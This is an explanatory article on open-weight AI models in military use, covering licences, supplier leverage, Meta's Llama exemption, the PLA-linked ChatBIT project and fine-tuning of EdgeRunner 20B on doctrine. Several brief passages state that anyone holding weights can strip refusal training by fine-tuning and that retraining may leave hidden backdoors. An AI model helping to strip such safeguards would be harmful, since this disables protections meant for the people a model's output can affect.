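# Open-weight AI models in defense as an alternative to dependence on closed labs

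## What open weights are and how a military can depend on an AI company

An open-weight model is an AI model whose maker publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine its output. Anyone with enough computing hardware can download, run and alter it. Most of the strongest AI models are closed. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, called closed labs, keep the weights private and sell access to the models. Armed forces use AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, cybersecurity, translation and target selection, and a military that relies on a closed lab for this work needs the company's continued consent. Open weights could reduce that dependence, but retired officers, companies and researchers disagree about by how much, and about what a military would give up in safety by using them.

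### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly using many examples. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the weights encode what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a copy takes up about 2.8 terabytes.

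A user needs more than the weights to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes; a full account of the architecture, meaning how the calculations fit together; and code that runs the model on any input. The user also needs specialised chips, electricity and people who can keep the system working. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that running capable models on infrastructure a state controls costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They report that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions in 2026 and is projected to cost one to three billion in late 2027. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, but the gap helps explain why most governments that want their own model start from someone else's weights.

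Organisations that start from someone else's weights usually fine-tune them, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as military reports or text in a language the maker neglected. Fine-tuning changes the weights and takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Some closed labs also sell fine-tuning through their own servers. Users who hold the weights can also shrink a model, by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of them, or merge several models into one. Makers train both closed and open models to refuse requests they consider unsafe, but anyone who holds the weights can remove this behaviour by fine-tuning.

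### From hosted service to permissive licence

How much of a model a military can inspect, change and keep depends on how it gets the model. Most commonly, the model stays on servers that the supplier controls, and the user sends text and gets text back. ChatGPT became available for unclassified Pentagon work this way in August 2026, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). For classified work, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) describes a cloud-only deployment. Under the agreement, OpenAI runs the safety filters around the model, updates the programs that detect prohibited uses, keeps its own security-cleared engineers involved, and can end the contract if the government breaks its terms. The user judges such a model by its outputs and keeps none of it when access ends.

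A supplier can also install a closed model inside the government's own networks. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, that after such a deployment it cannot see how the model is used, has no technical means of controlling it and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic made this claim as a litigant, to rebut the Pentagon's complaint that the company was interfering in military operations. If the claim is true, the installed copy would keep working during a dispute, but the military's right to keep using it would still depend on the contract, and improved versions would still have to come from the maker.

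With open weights, users receive the model files themselves. Many open-weight models have restrictive licences that let users run and fine-tune them under certain conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies Meta's Llama models this way. NTIA notes that conditions on use can be hard to enforce. They probably constrain a defence ministry or its contractors more than an anonymous downloader, since a ministry has legal staff and can be identified.

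A permissive licence removes most of that worry. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, a standard software licence that some model makers also use, grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy the work, build on it and pass it on. The maker cannot later withdraw that permission from a user who follows the licence's terms.

| Arrangement | What the user may inspect | What the user may change | What the user keeps |
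|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Outputs | Only what the supplier's tools allow | Nothing once access ends |
| Closed weights on government machines | Outputs, plus whatever the contract opens | Usually nothing without the supplier | The installed copy, while the contract allows |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, seldom the training data | The weights, within the licence's limits | The copy, on the licence's conditions |
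| Open weights, permissive licence (Apache 2.0) | The weights, seldom the training data | The weights, freely | The copy, permanently |

A military can keep a permanent copy of an open-weight model, but the copy will become outdated, and no open-weight licence obliges the maker to publish its next model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict future generations of the Chinese models that many states now treat as a safeguard against American pressure. They also discuss reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. They advise storing lawfully obtained weights, together with the means to run them, rather than counting on a download site staying open.

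Most open-weight models are not open source, although the terms are often used interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the maker must supply the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most makers of open-weight models supply neither. This limits what a military can learn from inspecting a model, because it can read every weight and still not know what code and data produced them. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese model that may deny the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and adds that retraining a model until it passes a set of tests does not prove that every unwanted behaviour or hidden backdoor is gone.

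Some military work cannot use hosted models because it runs on air-gapped systems, which are computers with no connection to outside networks. Armed forces use these systems to keep attackers away from sensitive data. Lilt, a company that translates and analyses foreign intelligence for the US military, has to install its software on government servers that work without the internet. It therefore used its own models or open ones such as Llama and Google's Gemma and could not use OpenAI's, which ran only online, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*, a digest of a WIRED article. The maker of an air-gapped model cannot monitor or repair it remotely, and someone has to carry each update in by hand. Files carried in this way can also bring in malware. Investigators think that Stuxnet, a worm built to attack air-gapped industrial controls, got in on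 infected thumb drives, as TechTarget recounts.

### What a supplier can do to a military user

A supplier can withdraw access, change the model, set rules for its use, raise its price, or become the only party that understands the system. These powers are strongest when the model is a hosted service.

The US government prompted the clearest recent withdrawal of AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned only on 1 July. A foreign military that rents an American model therefore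 depends on both the company and the US government.

Changing a model is less visible than withdrawing it. In *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, James Marks (2026), a retired US Army major general, warns that providers of closed models can alter algorithms, rewrite policies or restrict access overnight. He is arguing for open models and gives no case of this happening to a military unit, but OpenAI does have such power, since its agreement with the Pentagon leaves it full discretion over the safety filters. An update may repair a dangerous flaw or alter the behaviour of a system that officers have already tested and approved, and a user who sees only outputs will have trouble telling which has happened.

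The supplier restricts how its model can be used by writing an acceptable use policy into the contract. It also trains the model to refuse some requests or puts filters around it, and these restrictions act on a request before anyone has consulted the contract. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons set off its break with the Pentagon.

The evidence on price is more limited. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that systems built on open models can cost much less over the long term than ones that require continual payments to a closed provider. That is plausible, though a military with its own copy pays for chips and staff instead. The worry about price comes mostly from lock-in, the cost of switching suppliers once a military has adapted its software, data and staff to one.

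A military can also become locked in because the AI company keeps the knowledge of how to build and test its models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complains that the Pentagon buys access to AI while training, testing and development stay with the companies. Toh and Mullins similarly argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that a military that rents its models has limited capacity to oversee them or the data flows that feed them. Leaving a supplier is also slow. The Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and in September the Pentagon was still moving classified work off its models, with a target of October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

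### Prime contractors

Defence ministries depended on suppliers in this way long before they bought AI. A prime contractor contracts directly with the government for a system and manages the other suppliers. In US procurement law, *3.502-1 Definitions* defines a subcontractor as any other firm that provides supplies or services under the prime contract. An AI company can be either. OpenAI made its February 2026 agreement directly with the Pentagon, but language models from OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the tools in the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform owned by the data-analytics company Palantir.

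Prime contractors have leverage partly because the government has few substitutes for them. Toh and Mullins trace this to a policy that accelerated in the 1980s and 1990s, when the US government outsourced technology development and gave up much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons. After the Cold War, defence budgets fell and the industry merged into a handful of dominant firms, which left less of the competition that was supposed to hold prices down.

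Integration also gives a company leverage, because work done to fit one firm's system is largely wasted if the buyer switches to another's. Public money paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Maven contains data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and the software that turns this data into targeting recommendations. Palantir acts here as an integrator, a firm that builds models into the networks a military uses. Replacing a closed model inside Maven with an open one would reduce the military's dependence on the lab that made the closed model, but not its dependence on Palantir.

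Large contractors also have political influence, because they employ many people and lobby the officials who write their rules. Brookings sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, if a few closed labs dominate American AI. Companies lobby both for and against open weights. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among those that signed a public statement in favour of open weights, and in the same week OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing against them in Washington, as Woodward and Rogoyski record. Several of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or integration, which a military needs whichever model it runs.

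### Leverage and safety

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that holding a model it can adapt reduces any one lab's leverage over a military, because a government that holds the weights has the capability on its own terms and can't lose it when a vendor changes policy. This is right about control of the copy, but it leaves more doubt about whether the copy is good enough to replace what the lab sells. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of software exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged twenty with their safeguards switched off. Even McSpadden (2026), a retired US Air Force intelligence officer who wants the Pentagon to use more open models, expects some work on sensitive intelligence, advanced weapons and strategic planning to stay with closed ones.

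*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both safety benefits and risks of open weights. They spread power, remove single points of failure and make safety research easier, but users can trivially disable safeguards such as content filters and tamper with the model in other ways. Publication is also irreversible, and an army's adversaries can download the same models it can. Within the military, the tradeoff is narrower and concerns outside checks on how models are used. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If a military runs a copy that the maker cannot access, no outside company can make that check, so a military that wants one has to build and staff it itself.

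## Meta opens Llama to US national-security users

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight language models. Meta's terms bar military use, but in November 2024 the company exempted US national-security agencies and their contractors. Those users could then run a capable American model on their own machines with Meta's permission. They still depended on Meta for new models, and in April 2026 Meta began keeping its newest ones closed.

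### The ban in Llama's terms

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which anyone who downloads the model agrees to, prohibits using it, or letting others use it, for activities that risk death or bodily harm. The first examples it lists are military uses, warfare, nuclear applications and espionage. The same item covers anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for weapons and related technical data. Read literally, the policy applies to a mechanic who asks about a fighter jet's repair manual, which may fall under the export rules, as well as to an officer who picks targets. Separate clauses forbid writing malware and operating critical infrastructure.

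Meta has little means of enforcing any of this. It tells developers in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless they send them to Meta or publish them. Meta therefore finds out about a forbidden use when somebody reports it, for which the policy lists an email address, or when the user describes it in public, as a group of Chinese researchers did in 2024.

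### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024, Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), which described a paper written that June. In the paper, six Chinese researchers explained how they had built ChatBIT, a military chatbot, on an early version of Llama. Some worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

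Sources disagree about which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B as the base model, so the team may well have started from the first generation. Both models have 13 billion weights, few enough to run on a single good graphics card. The researchers fine-tuned theirs on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions, process intelligence and supply information for operational decisions. They wrote that they would later explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

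ChatBIT reportedly outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the best available. The researchers did not explain how they had defined performance, which makes the 90% figure hard to interpret. They also did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or computing power, and neither the institutions nor China's Defence Ministry replied to the agency's questions.

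Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the project had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train most such models. The comparison is a little unfair because Meta had already done the expensive training, and fine-tuning works with far less data, which is why the researchers wanted Llama. Pineau's doubt is still reasonable because a 13-billion-weight model from 2023 was weak, and fine-tuning it on military dialogue would mostly have taught it vocabulary and format without making it a good strategist.

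Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker that Washington considers tied to the PLA. The paper described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described Llama's use in "intelligence policing", where it processed large amounts of data to help police make decisions. Sunny Cheung, who studies Chinese technology at the Jamestown Foundation, told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to exploit open models. That seems right about the PLA's interest, but the papers are weak evidence of a fielded capability.

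Meta answered that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its policy, but did not describe anything it could do about such use. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, revisited ChatBIT the following July and also concluded that Meta struggles to enforce its ban on military applications of Llama 3, because anyone can modify a model after its release.

### The exemption of November 2024

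Three days after the Reuters report, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the companies supporting them. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists fourteen partners. Six sell cloud computing or data platforms (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, Databricks and Snowflake), and three are defence contractors (Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Anduril). Two supply the military with data and AI software (Palantir and Scale AI), and three are mainly consultancies (Deloitte, Booz Allen and Accenture Federal Services).

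The first uses ranged from aircraft maintenance to military planning. Oracle was building a tool on Llama to condense maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults sooner and return planes to service. Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help national-security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, work that led to its Defense Llama product. Lockheed Martin used the model to write code, analyse data and improve business processes.

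Lockheed Martin (2024) reported the same day that its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large quantities of company data on Lockheed's own premises, and that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using the tool. Lockheed could hardly have reached that number, or Meta signed up fourteen partners, in the three days after the Reuters story. The arrangements probably predate the news about ChatBIT, although the news may have hastened the announcement.

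Meta also had a political reason to speak up. Officials in Washington were arguing over whether companies should publish capable models at all, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had named the removal of safeguards as a security risk. A story about Chinese military use of Llama helped those who wanted restrictions. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) interprets the exemption as a move in that dispute, and Clegg's post supports this reading. Only a small part of the post concerns what the military will do with Llama. Much of the rest argues that a global standard for open AI models will emerge whether or not the United States takes part, as happened with Linux and Android, and that the standard should be American.

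Meta made the same exception for national-security agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Bloomberg. These countries share intelligence with the United States under the Five Eyes arrangement. Separately, the use policies for several later Llama versions, including Llama 4, withhold rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union. A German defence contractor could buy a product that an American company had built on such a model but had no right to build one itself.

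Meta's published terms barely reflect the exemption. In the second half of 2026, the Llama 3 policy on its developer site still contained the military ban, with no exceptions. In its FAQ, Meta tells government agencies and their partners to write to the company if the policy prohibits their intended use, and promises to consider requests case by case. An American agency's right to use Llama for military work therefore rests on Meta's announcement and any private agreement between the two. That is a weaker basis than an irrevocable licence such as Apache 2.0, although Meta cannot switch off a copy on a government server.

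### Whom the ban restrained

Before the exemption, Meta's ban on military use applied equally to the PLA and the Pentagon, but it mostly burdened the US armed forces. Lockheed Martin could not risk violating the ban, whereas Meta could not have enforced it by suing China's Academy of Military Science. Researchers tied to the PLA had already used Llama's weights and published papers about their work. The exemption ended this imbalance by permitting American national-security users to use the same weights.

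Meta's decision could not restore an American advantage in access to the model, because the United States and China can start from identical weights. Any advantage then depends on what each country adds: military data for fine-tuning, computing hardware, and engineers who can fit a model into working systems. The United States was strong in all three in 2024, so the same model could still help it more. Clegg's post does not discuss this possibility or mention ChatBIT.

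Clegg's comparison with Linux also supports his case less well when applied to armies. An American standard gives American firms influence over the tools, habits and products that develop around a model, which may be of considerable commercial value. But it gives Washington no leverage over a foreign army that downloads the weights once and runs them on an isolated network. Perhaps the most the United States gains from a rival's use of Llama is that American researchers can study the same base model for weaknesses. Fine-tuning may change those weaknesses, though, and an army has no reason to announce which model it uses.

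William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, did not think Meta could have avoided this by holding Llama back. He told Reuters that there was no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", given how much the best American and Chinese scientists collaborate. A 2023 paper from the centre counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published work related to general AI. Hannas's argument was debatable in 2024, when the best open models were still largely American. It has grown stronger since, because Chinese companies now publish better ones.

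The PLA appears to have moved to these domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned models by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, while only one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival family. It also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle in February 2025 that ran on DeepSeek's technology and could carry out support tasks by itself. A tender records what a unit wants to buy, and a manufacturer's demonstration is partly advertising, so neither establishes what Chinese units use in the field. But the shift makes sense, because a Chinese unit that uses DeepSeek gets a stronger model than ChatBIT's base, from a supplier under its own government's authority, and has no American terms to break. Withholding Llama now would therefore do very little to hinder the PLA, although in 2024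 it would have deprived ChatBIT's developers of their base model.

### What American users got from Llama

In September 2025 Meta published *How Meta Is Supporting US National Security With AI*, an account of the exemption's results. Its main example is SOFChat, which the start-up Legion Intelligence built with US Special Operations Command, the headquarters responsible for units such as the Army's Special Forces and the Navy SEALs. Meta describes SOFChat as the command's first organisation-wide generative AI platform and says special operations forces use it to produce intelligence reports "18 times faster" and process video nine times faster.

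Both figures come from Meta, which doesn't explain how it measured either. A reader cannot tell what kind of report it means, how many people took part, who timed them, or whether the reports were as accurate as the ones they replaced. The gain also depends heavily on whether the timing included checking the draft. If an analyst needs three hours to write a report by hand, eighteen times faster is ten minutes. If the analyst then spends an hour checking the draft against its sources, the whole job takes seventy minutes, which is about two and a half times faster than by hand. The tool would still be valuable, but intelligence reports can't safely go unchecked, since language models make errors in fluent prose and somebody may act on them.

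The rest of Meta's account is more modest and easier to believe. Lockheed Martin used Llama in training and flight simulation work for the US Air Force, the Navy and foreign pilots. Its Skunk Works division, which develops advanced aircraft, built a virtual expert on the Joint Simulation Environment, a government simulator, to help software engineers new to the system learn how it works and write compatible code. Meta claims that engineers worked faster in areas where they had little experience, as one would expect with a good assistant that has access to the manuals, but it gives no figure. Meta also mentions EdgeRunner AI, which runs a Llama-based model on ordinary laptops for troops without a connection.

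None of this came from an independent evaluator, and both Meta and its partners had a commercial interest. The account does establish that a military command and a major contractor adopted Llama for reasons that match the case for open weights. Meta stresses that organisations can keep "complete control" of the model and their data inside their own infrastructure. Lockheed has that control because it runs LMText Navigator on its premises, but an agency that reaches Llama through another company's cloud has less of it. Much of the 2024 programme relied on such hosting. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the models for governments on secure clouds, while IBM offered them inside data centres that the agencies managed themselves. An agency that uses a hosted Llama depends on the host for daily service, but unlike a closed lab's customer, it can switch providers without changing models because several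 companies can host the same weights.

Special Operations Command depends on Legion for SOFChat, much as Maven's users depend on Palantir. Legion would probably have to do much of the work of replacing Llama.

### Meta's turn to closed models

By the time Meta published its account, it had already released Llama 4, in April 2025, which would be its last Llama model for some time. Willison (2026) noted in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* that a year passed before Meta released a successor. The new model ran only on Meta's servers. Selected users could try a private preview of its API, while ordinary users had to log in with a Facebook or Instagram account.

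Muse Spark was the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division formed the previous year. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), it was a clean break from Llama, which had met a middling reception from users and in independent rankings. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the Muse family would include new open models but gave no date in the announcement. A contractor with products built on Llama now had no newer Llama to move to and could not download the model that had replaced it.

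Meta partly reversed course over the next six months. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called a step up from Llama's. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that this licence is more permissive than any Llama licence and has no acceptable use annex. Llama's annex contained the military ban, so Meta's terms for Glimmer allow any army to use it without an exemption.

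Buyers who hoped for a larger open model had to wait until 15 October, when Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and derives from the August version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had released an improved closed model, Muse Spark 1.3, at the start of September, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would open the weights. A few days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta had also introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed.

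| Model | Date | How Meta supplies it | Military use under Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Weights published, restrictive licence | Barred, with an exemption for US and some allied agencies |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Hosted by Meta | No copy to hold |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights published, Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Weights published, Muse Model License | Barred |
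| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | No copy to hold |

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports remarks by Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, on the policy behind this. Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but it wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and Wang's is the one that matters to a military planner, because it means an army relying on Meta's published weights should expect them to remain less advanced than the models Meta sells.

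Futurum Group argues that publishing a small model costs Meta almost nothing, because the company earns its money from advertising and was never going to make much from selling access to a model of that size. OpenAI and Anthropic do sell access and would lose revenue. On this argument, Meta should release models less freely as they become good enough to charge for. Its 2026 releases roughly fit that pattern, since the smallest model is free of conditions, a larger one has a restrictive licence, and the best one is closed. A defence ministry has no influence over these decisions because, although it may be a large customer for some contractors, it matters little to a company that sells advertising to most of the world.

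### What Muse Spark Open offers a military, and what its licence forbids

Muse Spark Open's technical design suits military users well. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights to produce each token. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and up to a million tokens of input at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the whole model on two Apple Mac Studios, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight the model needs 816 gigabytes, so it just fits. The weights used for each token take up about 42 gigabytes, and the chip can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so the model could produce up to about thirty tokens a second for a single user. That would serve a small team at an outpost with no network connection, but a headquarters would need more hardware.

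The model is also easy to adapt. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers who work on the PyTorch machine-learning software, announces support for fine-tuning from the first day. According to the post, Meta gave this version extra safety training because people would run it without the filters that surround Meta's own services. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks this training lowered the model's score on a widely used index of AI capability by only about one point.

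*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the licence for Meta's new flagship open model prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Two years earlier, Meta had exempted American agencies from the same rule for Llama. Its announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions neither the ban nor an exemption. Meta may grant exemptions privately, as it offers to do for Llama in its FAQ, and given its history it would probably be receptive to an American request. Until it does, the licence bars US contractors from building the model into weapons programmes, as Llama's licence barred military use before November 2024.

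According to Lambert, the conditions also cover the model's derivatives and outputs. A contractor could not escape the ban by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. The contractor might also breach the licence by using Muse Spark Open to generate training data for a different military model, a common practice when real records are scarce or secret. Lambert notes that the licence permits internal research and applications. An army would want Meta to confirm in writing whether using the model in its payroll office counts as an internal application or a military use.

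Riley reports that a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service and has taken in more than $20 million of gross revenue over twelve months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month across the company's entire business. The discrepancy makes no difference to a military, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle far exceed both figures. Llama's terms had a comparable requirement only for services with more than 700 million users. Meta can decide which large companies may offer Muse Spark Open and at what price, so an agency that wanted several hosts to compete for its business could find that Meta had a say in every offer. An agency could avoid this by running the model itself if it had the hardware and staff.

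Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence, which no court has tested, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He is probably right about start-ups. A prime contractor can't plan on that basis, because its customers and competitors read its contracts, and it would be embarrassing if an audit found a licence breach inside a classified programme. Foreign armies outside American reach have less to worry about. According to Kitson, Wang told reporters that he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regarded adoption abroad as a good outcome. Meta can't tell a Chinese software company from a Chinese military institute once either has the files, and the team behind ChatBIT included both university and army researchers. The ban therefore works in 2026 as it did in 2024, and is likely to hold back American contractors more than the PLA.

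### What a military keeps when releases stop

The main achievement of the 2024 exemption is that national-security users could keep using Llama after Meta turned to Muse. A copy on a government server works as well today as on the day it was installed. SOFChat kept running, and the 40,000 users at Lockheed kept their tool.

However, a model is only safe from withdrawal once somebody has saved a copy. Meta's FAQ explains that developers can't find Llama 3.1 70B because Llama 3.3 70B replaced it. The newer model may well be better, but a military that has tested and approved one version wants that exact version, and may need to reinstall it years later after a hardware failure. Other sites may still carry the old files, but an agency doesn't have to search for them if it has stored its own copy and the software to run it.

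The stored copy becomes less useful over time. Llama 4's training data doesn't cover later events, and Meta is not obliged to correct flaws that researchers find in the model. Users can partly compensate by supplying current documents with each question, such as a report on a new missile, and by fine-tuning the model on newer material. Neither method greatly improves an old model's reasoning or enables it to carry out long tasks by itself, the areas where newer models have improved most.

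A contractor that replaces Llama with a model of a different design must fine-tune again, because the earlier adjustments won't work in the new model. It can reuse the training examples, the tests that officers wrote to decide whether a model was good enough, and the software that connects the model to military data. But an agency can easily fail to own these parts. If Legion or Scale AI holds them, the government has the weights of an ageing model and must go back to the contractor for most of what it needs to replace the model.

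It also needs a successor to move to. In October 2026, an American agency could take Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that came with no conditions, ask Meta for an exemption to use Muse Spark Open, or turn to other American publishers and accept some loss of quality. Riley records that in Meta's own results for JobBench, a test of AI agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, while Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, scored 31.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 27.2. Meta chose which results to publish, and one test can exaggerate a gap, but Lambert also judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin when it appeared. Excluding it and Beam, the first model from the company Reflection, he counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western ones. If the US military refuses Chinese models on security grounds, it therefore has few to choose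 from, and Meta had barred military use of the best one.

There is more than one American supplier of open models, and the options change quickly. Between April 2025 and August 2026, Meta published no open successor to Llama 4, while other American companies, including OpenAI, released open models. A contractor that had kept its data and tests in order could have switched to one of those, but one that relied on Llama as a permanent source of free improvements would have spent sixteen months waiting for Meta to decide what to offer.

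## Fine-tuning open models for military work

Open models contain plenty of general knowledge about war but much less about a particular army's acronyms, procedures and doctrine (official guidance on how to fight). Fine-tuning is the usual way to fill that gap. In October 2025 the American start-up EdgeRunner AI reported that it had fine-tuned a model small enough to run on a laptop to match GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on military questions. The published tests support the claim that a small model can learn to answer questions about doctrine roughly as well as GPT-5 did, but not that it can match GPT-5 on military work in general. If it could, an army would have little reason to rent leading closed models.

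### Turning manuals into training data

EdgeRunner 20B is based on gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion weights that OpenAI published in August 2025. Most military knowledge is in manuals, but people use chat models by asking questions. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated process that converts military documents and websites into questions with answers.

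The company's software extracts the text of each document and cuts it into chunks. One language model summarises the whole document. Another model receives one chunk and that summary, and writes several question-and-answer pairs about the chunk. The summary provides context, since a page from the middle of a manual may mention "the unit" or "the fourth step" without identifying the unit or procedure. The team got more relevant and accurate pairs this way than from isolated chunks.

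A different model then checks every pair for clarity, completeness and agreement with doctrine. It passes the good ones, rewrites those with small faults such as bad formatting, and discards the rest. This left 1.6 million records, too many for people to read, so their accuracy depends mainly on the checking model. If it makes the same error about a procedure as the model that wrote the answer, the error goes into the training data.

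### Training the model and fitting it on a laptop

The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers in these records more likely. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, has to be very small. In one pair of otherwise identical runs, a tenfold higher learning rate raised the error on infantry questions from 35% above the final model's to 515% above it. The team made more than 40 full runs to find good settings. The final version went through the data ten times, in batches of 1,536 records.

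OpenAI had released most of gpt-oss-20b's weights compressed to about four bits each. Rounding at that precision would erase most of the small changes made in fine-tuning, so the team expanded the weights to 16 bits, trained the model and compressed it again. Compression reduces the size of 20 billion weights from 40 gigabytes to little more than 10, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

The compressed model runs at a usable speed on a laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 95 tokens a second on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, compared with 155 for GPT-5 on OpenAI's servers. Answers in their military tests averaged about 2,600 tokens, most of them presumably reasoning that the user does not need to read. An answer of that length takes about half a minute on the Pro and nearly two minutes on the Air. Either delay would be acceptable for a staff officer,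 but two minutes is a long wait for a medic treating a casualty.

### The comparison with GPT-5

EdgeRunner AI built four test sets for the comparison. It produced three by adapting the process used to create the training data, and three US Army officers vetted them. These sets contain 180 questions on combat arms (mostly infantry), 446 for combat medics and 5,000 on general military subjects. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the fourth set, 142 questions on cyber operations, without AI help. The team also removed training records that closely matched test questions.

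Both models answered every question at low, medium and high effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. A judge model, Atla Selene 1, compared each reply with the reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect. Each pair of numbers in the table gives EdgeRunner 20B's error and then GPT-5's, both as a percentage above or below GPT-5's error at medium effort.

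| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | −4 / +1, tie | −27 / 0, tie | −28 / +10, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | +22 / +33, tie | +32 / 0, tie | +52 / −10, loss |
| Cyber | 142 | +104 / +65, tie | +39 / 0, tie | +43 / +57, tie |
| General military | 5,000 | +10 / +4, loss | −5 / 0, win | −6 / −1, win |

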